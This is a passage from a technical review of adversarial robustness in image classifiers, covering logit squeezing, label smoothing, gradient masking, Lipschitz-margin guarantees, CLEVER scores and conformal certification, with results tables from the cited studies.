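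Logit squeezing leaves the labels alone and penalises the logits themselves:

$$L + \beta\,\|z\|_F$$

where $\|z\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared logits in a training batch and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, introduced it. A network can reduce this penalty just by scaling down its logits, which doesn't move the boundary.

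### The effect of random noise

On their own, both methods failed completely in the MNIST experiments of Shafahi and colleagues. They worked much better when training also added random Gaussian noise to the images. The table shows accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.3. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, except in the longest run, where it is 0.3:

| Training | Unperturbed | PGD |
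|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 99.09% | 11.24% |
| Smoothing alone, $\alpha = 0.75$ | 99.37% | 0.00% |
| Smoothing with noise, $\alpha = 0.75$ | 99.23% | 78.35% |
| Squeezing alone, $\beta = 2$ | 64.14% | 0.00% |
| Squeezing with noise, $\beta = 2$ | 99.21% | 79.13% |
| Smoothing with noise, $\alpha = 0.95$, longest run | 99.25% | 83.60% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% |

The two gaps help explain the pattern. Smoothing alone shrinks the gradient gap, but the logit gap also collapses and the ratio falls slightly. Noise alone widens the logit gap and reduces the gradient gap a little. Smoothing and noise together sharply reduce the gradient gap, because the gradients become shorter and better aligned. Squeezing with noise also shortens the gradients but aligns them much less. Unlike adversarial training, it widens the logit gap.

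Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the penalties alone control the network only at the training images, while adversarial examples lie slightly away from such images. Adding noise extends the penalties to the surrounding inputs. Even so, the best model, trained for two million iterations, scored almost 10 points below adversarial training.

### Can the two methods replace adversarial training?

On CIFAR-10 the results looked better. One squeezed model, with $\beta = 10$ and noise of 30 levels out of 255, beat the adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues on every attack that Shafahi and colleagues ran on both. It also took about a quarter of the computation to train. The budget is 8/255:

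| Attack | Squeezed with noise | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.49% | 87.25% |
| FGSM, cross-entropy | 72.08% | 56.22% |
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | 52.30% | 45.84% |
| PGD, 20 steps, logit difference | 49.73% | 46.90% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, logit difference | 40.94% | not reported |

The squeezed model loses its advantage in the last row, where a 1,000-step attack brings its accuracy below the 44.0% that the adversarially trained model keeps under AutoAttack. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the squeezed model is less robust to such strong attacks, but argue that it is still better on unperturbed images, against weaker attacks and against adversarial examples made for another model.

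For some of the smoothed models, accuracy under attack also depends suspiciously on the attacker's loss. One has 46.82% accuracy when PGD uses cross-entropy but 19.27% when it uses the logit difference, while the adversarially trained model's two figures are within about a point of each other. Another smoothed model has 33.89% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 2.04% under FGSM. A single-step attack beating an iterative one is a common warning sign of gradient masking, but models with similar settings behaved differently, so this could also be a failed training run or an error in the table.

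On CIFAR-100, the better squeezed model has 26.00% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD, against 16.50% for adversarial training, but this baseline is easier to beat because its training used only two-step PGD examples. Seguin and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 19.3% accuracy under two of AutoAttack's attacks, a harder test, even though it was much less accurate on unperturbed images. Increasing the PGD attack from 7 to 200 steps lowered the squeezed model's accuracy by 11 points, compared with less than 4 for the two-step baseline.

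### Stronger attacks on logit pairing and squeezing

Logit squeezing came from work on adversarial logit pairing, a defence that penalises the squared difference between a network's logits for an image and for its adversarial version. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed clean logit pairing, which applies the penalty to pairs of unperturbed images, and found it competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

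Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. At a budget of 16/255, up to 1,000 steps of PGD towards a random wrong class reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network predict that class for 98.6% of images. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code alone lowered accuracy a lot. Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface, which slowed the attack but did not stop it. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

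Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the versions that don't use adversarial examples. No trained models were available, so they followed the recipe of Kannan and colleagues, including the Gaussian noise. They first ran PGD with its usual settings, then with larger and more numerous steps, and finally from many random starting points (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10). The MNIST budget is 0.3 and the CIFAR-10 budget is 16/255, twice the usual one:

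| Dataset and training | Usual PGD | Larger, more steps | Many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Logit squeezing looks more robust than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under the usual attack, but less robust under the strongest attack. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs would also have been misleading, since it left the squeezed MNIST model with 54.1% accuracy.

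Shafahi and colleagues trained different models from these, but their MNIST settings are close. With the same penalty strength and noise level, they report 72.44% under 40-step PGD, almost the same as the 70.6% that later fell to 5.0%, so their MNIST model would probably fall a long way too. The fall to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence about their model there, because they used a much heavier penalty and more noise, and because that result was measured at twice the budget.

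### Label smoothing and gradient masking

Fu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with $\alpha = 0.9$, no noise and no adversarial examples. Under ordinary PGD it looked far more robust than adversarial training:

| Attack at 8/255 | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 20 steps, logit difference | 74.10% | 50.73% |
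| Each wrong class in turn | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| AutoAttack's PGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from diversified starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD examples made for an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

The diversified attack chooses starting points that change the logits in varied directions, and the smoothed network classified almost no image correctly under it. The last row shows that an attacker with no access to the smoothed network could reduce its accuracy to 8% using adversarial examples made for an ordinary network. The smoothed network still had adversarial examples, but its own gradients didn't lead to them. Changing the loss to a logit difference had almost no effect, so the cause isn't the softmax saturation that affected defensive distillation.

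Fu and colleagues say they don't know why smoothing has this effect. They reject Ma and colleagues' explanation, imbalanced gradients, as too absolute. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, suggest that smoothing flattens the loss only close to the training data, which makes adversarial examples farther out harder to find. They trained a network on one-step adversarial examples that started from a large random perturbation, and varied only the smoothing. Smoothing raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from zero to about 75%. When they trained on ten-step examples instead, most of the inflation disappeared.

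Shafahi and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked their CIFAR-10 squeezed model for masking:

- With a budget that allowed any change to the image, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.00%.
- Nine random restarts of 20-step PGD lowered accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.86%.
- The loss surface around the first eight validation images looked smooth, both in random directions and along the attack direction.

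The unlimited-budget check used only eight images, and it rules out only the crudest masking, since the defences with imbalanced gradients passed it too. The restarts are more reassuring, but there were only nine, at 20 steps each, and Mosbach and colleagues needed thousands on MNIST. Shafahi and colleagues describe the effect of extra steps as small, although going from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by nearly 9 points. Their model may well have some real robustness on CIFAR-10, but 40.94% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

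### Why copying the logits isn't enough

Seguin and colleagues ran a more direct test of whether the logits of a robust network make it robust. They trained a student network on unperturbed images to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained teacher. The student kept 30.4% accuracy under two of AutoAttack's attacks, compared with 41.5% for the teacher, so the teacher's logits do carry information about robustness. They then altered the logits before training new students:

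| Logits given to the student | Unperturbed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher's, unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top logit kept, the rest shuffled among the other classes | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| Same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values, ordinary teacher's ranking of classes | 87.9% | 0.0% |

In the last row, every training image has the same set of logit values as in the first, and therefore the same gap between the two largest. Only the order of the classes has changed, but all the robustness is gone, so the sizes of the logits can't have been what made the first student robust. It seems to have learned from the similarities between classes in the teacher's outputs for each image, including the teacher's mistakes. Seguin and colleagues conclude that simple penalties on logits are unlikely to produce robust networks.

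The ratio is a better target than the logits because it includes the gradients, but it still describes the network at only one point. Shafahi and colleagues found that less noise during training gave larger ratios and better resistance to FGSM, while more noise gave better resistance to iterative attacks. The model with the largest ratio therefore wasn't the most robust. Their squeezed CIFAR-10 model was about 20 points less accurate under 20-step PGD on cross-entropy than under FGSM, twice the drop of the adversarially trained model. Training can evidently raise the ratio by flattening the network near each image, without moving the boundary by the same amount.

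Adversarial training also raises the ratio, but it searches the neighbourhood of each image for mistakes, while penalties applied at the image itself do not. A higher ratio is therefore weaker evidence of robustness in a network trained to have small logits or gradients than the same ratio is in an adversarially trained one. Such penalties can still be useful, since networks trained with the loss-gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues held up well under AutoAttack on ImageNet.

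### Regulating logits within adversarial training

These penalties can also supplement adversarial training. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, argue that adversarial logit pairing works partly by squeezing the logits. Halving all of a network's logits halves the difference between any two of them and reduces the pairing penalty to a quarter. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, pairing roughly halved the variance of the logits. Adding plain squeezing to adversarial training gave slightly more than half of pairing's improvement, while adding squeezing to pairing made the results worse. They measured this improvement with only ten steps of PGD.

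Under the stronger attacks of Mosbach and colleagues, logit pairing helped mainly when adversarial training used batches that were half unperturbed, where it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 7.3% to 10.5%. With fully adversarial batches, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 6.4%. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes adversarial training with extra images that another classifier had labelled. Label smoothing on those uncertain labels lowered robust accuracy, with no clear relation to the amount of smoothing, even though it should have helped with labelling errors.

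In *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, Yin and Ruan (2024) introduce logit-oriented adversarial training (LOAT), mainly to recover the accuracy on unperturbed images that adversarial training loses. They find that the relation between this loss and the difference in logit gap between correctly classified and misclassified images changes sign during training. LOAT therefore penalises a rough substitute for the difference, in one direction in the first epoch and in the opposite direction in roughly the last ten or more. The substitute is the spread of the probabilities among the wrong classes, which doesn't include the correct class's lead. The full version adds a form of logit pairing.

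Yin and Ruan added the full version to three kinds of adversarial training on two networks, using CIFAR-10 and a million generated images. In all six comparisons, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 2.3 points on unperturbed images and by 0.3 to 3.2 points under 40-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.0. The smaller network trained with MART gained the most under PGD, 3.2 points, but only 0.2 under AutoAttack, so most of the images it newly classified correctly under PGD were still misclassified under the stronger attack.

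## From an estimate at one point to a guarantee over a neighbourhood

The linear distance estimate can be too large because the gradient gap may grow on the way to the decision boundary. Dividing the logit gap by the largest gradient gap anywhere in the neighbourhood avoids this error. No perturbation smaller than the resulting ratio can change the decision, as long as it stays within the neighbourhood. But the largest gradient gap is hard to find, since a backward pass gives the gap at only one point.

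### The theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved this for any classifier whose logits have continuous input gradients. Let $B(x,R)$ be the ball of all inputs within $\ell_p$ distance $R$ of the image, and let $G_j(R)$ be the largest gradient gap to competitor $j$ in that ball:

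$$G_j(R) = \max_{x' \in B(x,R)} \|\nabla_x z_y(x') - \nabla_x z_j(x')\|_q$$

For a correctly classified image, no perturbation of size up to $\alpha$ changes the decision, where

$$\alpha = \max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{\min_{j \neq y} \frac{z_y - z_j}{G_j(R)},\ R\right\}$$

To prove it, take any perturbation $\delta$ no larger than $R$. The straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ stays inside the ball, and the lead at its end is the lead at the start plus all the changes along the way:

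$$z_y(x+\delta) - z_j(x+\delta) = z_y - z_j + \int_0^1 \delta^\top\left(\nabla_x z_y(x+t\delta) - \nabla_x z_j(x+t\delta)\right)dt$$

By Hölder's inequality, the expression inside the integral is at least $-\|\delta\|_p\,G_j(R)$. The logit gap at the perturbed input is therefore positive as long as $\|\delta\|_p$ is smaller than the logit gap at the original input divided by $G_j(R)$. The argument covers only perturbations of norm up to $R$, so the guaranteed radius can't exceed $R$.

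The choice of $R$ is a compromise, because a larger ball may contain steeper slopes. Take the earlier example in which the lead after moving $x$ is $1 - x - 5x^2$. The linear distance estimate is 1 and the true distance is 0.358:

| $R$ | Steepest slope within $R$ | Lead divided by that slope | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

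The best guarantee is 0.27, about three quarters of the true distance. The curvature bound was exact here because it lets the slope steepen gradually, while the theorem assumes the steepest slope the whole way. But the theorem doesn't require a limit on how fast the gradients change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extended the theorem to ReLU networks by using the steepest slope in any direction, which stays finite even where the gradient jumps.

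Because the ball includes the image itself, $\alpha$ is never larger than the linear distance estimate. For a linear classifier, the gradient gap is the same everywhere, so $\alpha$ equals the estimate. The guarantee also has the same two invariances as the ratio.

To apply the theorem, Hein and Andriushchenko compute an upper limit on $G_j(R)$, which makes the guaranteed radius smaller but keeps the guarantee valid. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's slope depends only on that unit's input, which can change by at most $R$ times the length of its weight vector. This gives a highest and a lowest slope for every unit, and combining the worst cases gives an upper limit on the gradient gap. The method works in principle for deeper networks, but the computation grows rapidly because almost every path through the network must be treated separately.

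Hein and Andriushchenko therefore report guarantees only for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. They also trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the gradient gaps at the training images. Their attack needed perturbations two to three times as large to succeed against it as against networks trained with standard regularisation, but they could not compute a guarantee for the 32-layer network.

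### One constant for the whole network

A coarser guarantee uses a single number for every image. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of the logit map is the smallest number for which an $\ell_2$ change of size $e$ in the input always moves the list of logits by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most $Le$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no $\ell_2$ change of size $e$ alters the decision if

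$$z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j > \sqrt{2}\,L\,e$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ comes from the worst-case change in the logits. If the correct class's logit falls by $a$ and a competitor's rises by $b$, the lead shrinks by $a + b$. Since $a^2 + b^2$ can be at most $(Le)^2$, the sum is largest when $a = b = Le/\sqrt{2}$, which gives $\sqrt{2}Le$.

The photograph of the cat has a logit margin of 2. If $L$ is 2, the guarantee reaches a distance of 0.71, which covers the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. If the best bound we can prove on $L$ is 80, the guarantee shrinks to 0.018, which is only enough to cover a change of less than 5 levels out of 255 in one pixel value.

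This is the bound of Jakubovitz and Giryes with $L$ in place of the size of the Jacobian at the image. Using $L$ turns the estimate into a guarantee, but the guarantee is about as loose as the estimate. In the linear three-class example, $L$ is 3.67 and the guaranteed $\ell_2$ distance is 0.19, while the true distance is 0.71.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that treats each competitor separately. It needs a Lipschitz constant only for the layers before the last one, and the guaranteed distance is the feature margin divided by that constant. In the three-class example, which has only a last layer, this gives the exact distance, 0.71.

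### Why the guarantee is short for ordinary networks

The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, so researchers usually compute a constant for each layer and multiply them. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that this product is never smaller than the network's exact constant. It can be far larger, because the two are equal only if every layer stretches most in the direction that the layers before it stretched most. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of 1,024, even if no perturbation grows nearly that much.

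Errors in the individual constants multiply too. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, a smooth activation function whose true constant is 1/4. With three layers of sigmoids, this error alone would make the product 64 times too large.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each step of the argument loses. They compared an ordinary small network for MNIST with one trained for a long guarantee:

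| Step that shortens the guarantee | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying layer constants instead of using the network's own constant | 39.9 times | 1.42 times |
| Using one constant for all inputs instead of one for the neighbourhood | 1.13 times | 1.02 times |
| Using the neighbourhood's constant instead of attacking the image | 1.82 times | 1.15 times |

These factors are estimates because they rely on the steepest gradients the researchers found and on distances from DeepFool. For the ordinary network they multiply to about 82, nearly all of it from multiplying the layers. The median guarantee was 0.012, enough to cover changing about nine pixel values by one level each, while the median DeepFool distance was 0.97.

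Hein and Andriushchenko argued that a single Lipschitz constant for all inputs is too crude, because a good classifier is nearly flat over large regions and steep only between classes. On CIFAR-10, their global guarantees were on average only 13% to 24% as large as their local ones. But they computed the global constant by multiplying the layers' constants, which also loosens the guarantee. Measurements by Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest that this multiplication may account for most of the gap.

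### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

Lipschitz-margin training makes the guarantee part of the objective. For a chosen distance $c$, it adds $\sqrt{2}\,c\,L$ to every logit except the correct one before computing the loss. With $c = 1$ and $L = 1$, the cat's logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 4, 3.41 and 1.41, and the loss rises from 0.14 to 0.49. Scaling up the logits doesn't offset the added term, because $L$ grows in proportion. Estimating $L$ takes about as much computation as adding one image to each training batch.

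On MNIST, this training raised the median guarantee from 0.012 to 1.02. For half the images, provably no perturbation up to that length changes the predicted class. The new median is slightly more than the median distance DeepFool needed against the ordinary network. The guarantee is much weaker against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, because changing all 784 pixel values by 0.036 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 1.02. On the same architecture, a slower method designed for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations guaranteed robustness to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for more than 94% of images.

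Larger networks are harder to certify. On photographs of house numbers, a 16-layer network trained this way had a median guarantee of only 0.029 and an accuracy of 96.4%, compared with about 98.3% for ordinary training. Changing some layers and training for a longer distance raised the median guarantee to 0.08 but lowered accuracy to 86%. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack of size 0.5, the first network kept 55% accuracy, compared with 21% for the ordinary one. Its true robustness is somewhere between the guarantee and the attack result, which are far apart.

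Another approach is to build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1. An orthogonal weight matrix rotates or reflects its input without stretching it, and Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. ReLUs also have a constant of 1, so the product for the whole stack is at most 1 however deep the network is. In any such network, a logit margin of 2 guarantees that no perturbation smaller than 1.41 changes the prediction. Raw logit margins can therefore be compared as guarantees across these networks.

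### CLEVER

Most image classifiers have no useful guarantee of this kind. For these networks, Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which estimates the largest gradient gap by sampling:

1. Draw many random points from a ball around the image, in batches.
2. Compute the gradient gap at each point and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and use its upper end as an estimate of $G_j(R)$.
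4. Divide the logit gap by this estimate, and cap the result at $R$.

Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in random samples behave. It allows the maximum to be estimated as higher than the largest value sampled, which matters because a finite sample will probably miss the true maximum. The linear distance estimate is similar to CLEVER with a single sample taken at the image itself.

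CLEVER needs only gradients, so Weng and colleagues could apply it to large ImageNet networks such as ResNet and Inception-v3. They report that its scores agree well with the distances that strong attacks find. They also report better scores for networks with defensive distillation, but this is weak support for the scores, since Carlini and Wagner found that distillation increased the distance to adversarial examples only modestly.

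Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". An attack can overestimate the distance to the boundary, and CLEVER was supposed to avoid this by estimating a lower bound. But if the samples miss the steep gradients because of gradient masking, CLEVER overestimates the distance too.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the lead is 1 almost everywhere within a distance of 1, but falls to −1 between 0.100 and 0.101 on one side. The slope there is 2,000, but that stretch is only 0.05% of the interval, so a thousand random samples miss it 61% of the time. When they do, every sampled slope is zero, so no extrapolation helps, and the score is 1 although the true distance is about 0.1.

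In reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) argues that CLEVER uses logits, which don't saturate as softmax probabilities do, and that random samples are likely to fall outside a region with masked gradients. If a network processes the image with a non-differentiable step, the paper replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a technique from Athalye and colleagues. The paper demonstrates this on a 121-layer ImageNet network and also adds a second version of the score, based on a guarantee for twice-differentiable classifiers.

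Using logits deals with saturation, and the smooth approximation helps when the evaluator knows which step causes the masking. The argument about random samples is less convincing, because random sampling missed the adversarial examples in the models with imbalanced gradients. Even without masking, CLEVER's estimate of the largest gradient gap can be too low. Goodfellow is therefore right that a CLEVER score is not a guarantee, although it may still be useful for comparing networks without masked gradients.

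### A guarantee for six mild changes

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, obtain a guarantee for ordinary networks by giving up worst-case perturbations. They consider six mild operations:

- rotation by 2 degrees
- a 10% increase in brightness
- a 10% increase in contrast
- slight Gaussian noise
- slight blur
- JPEG compression

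They start from the same inequality as Tsuzuku and colleagues, but use the logit change that an operation actually causes. If an operation moves the logits by $\Delta$, it can change the decision only if the logit margin is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$. This requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor a guarantee that covers every perturbation as long as the longest operation. Such a guarantee would be wasteful because a perturbation's length is a poor predictor of whether it changes the decision. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the images about half as much as the brightness increase did, but it changed 21.7% of the decisions, compared with 2.8% for the brightness increase.

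Measuring $\Delta$ for a new image would require running all six operations on it. Kalita and Singh avoid this with conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from other images. For each of $n$ calibration images, which need no labels, they compute $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest of the six logit changes. For an error level $\beta$, the threshold is the $m$-th smallest of these values, where $m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$. With 1,000 images and $\beta = 0.05$, it is the 951st smallest. They certify a new image if its logit margin exceeds the threshold.

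A certified image can change class only if its value is above the threshold. Suppose the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every ordering of the 1,001 images is equally likely. Its value is then among the 50 largest with probability at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%. So the probability that the rule certifies an image and one of the six operations still changes its class is at most $\beta$.

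Kalita and Singh tested this in 84 runs, with seven pretrained networks on four datasets and three random seeds:

| Error level $\beta$ | Images certified | Certified but changed class | Highest in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

No run exceeded its limit, but some runs hardly test the rule. At the 5% level, the rule certified on average only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for convolutional networks, so the limit would hold even if all of them changed class. The limit is also a share of all images, not just the certified ones, so when 23.2% are certified, it would allow more than a fifth of those to change class. The observed share was below one in a thousand.

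A better test is the share of images whose own value exceeded the threshold, whether or not the rule certified them. This share was significantly above $\beta$ in 6 of the 84 runs, close to the four or so expected by chance.

The guarantee depends on the calibration images being similar to the new ones, so it doesn't formally cover the retinal scans in the study, whose calibration and test sets had different mixes of diagnoses. When Kalita and Singh applied a threshold set on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to corrupted ones, none of the certified images changed class. That is reassuring, but the rule certified at most 0.8% of the corrupted images.

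The detector of Ngnawé and colleagues also uses a logit-margin threshold, but they set it by attacking images. Their threshold therefore concerns worst-case perturbations, though it comes with no such guarantee. Kalita and Singh's rule does not protect against an attacker who chooses the perturbation.

A large logit margin also can't show that an image is free of tampering. In a separate experiment on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh found that after PGD with a budget of 8/255, a randomly chosen attacked image had a higher top class probability than a randomly chosen unaltered one about 98% of the time. Attacked images aren't exchangeable with ordinary calibration images, so the rule might certify them because of the confidence the attack created.
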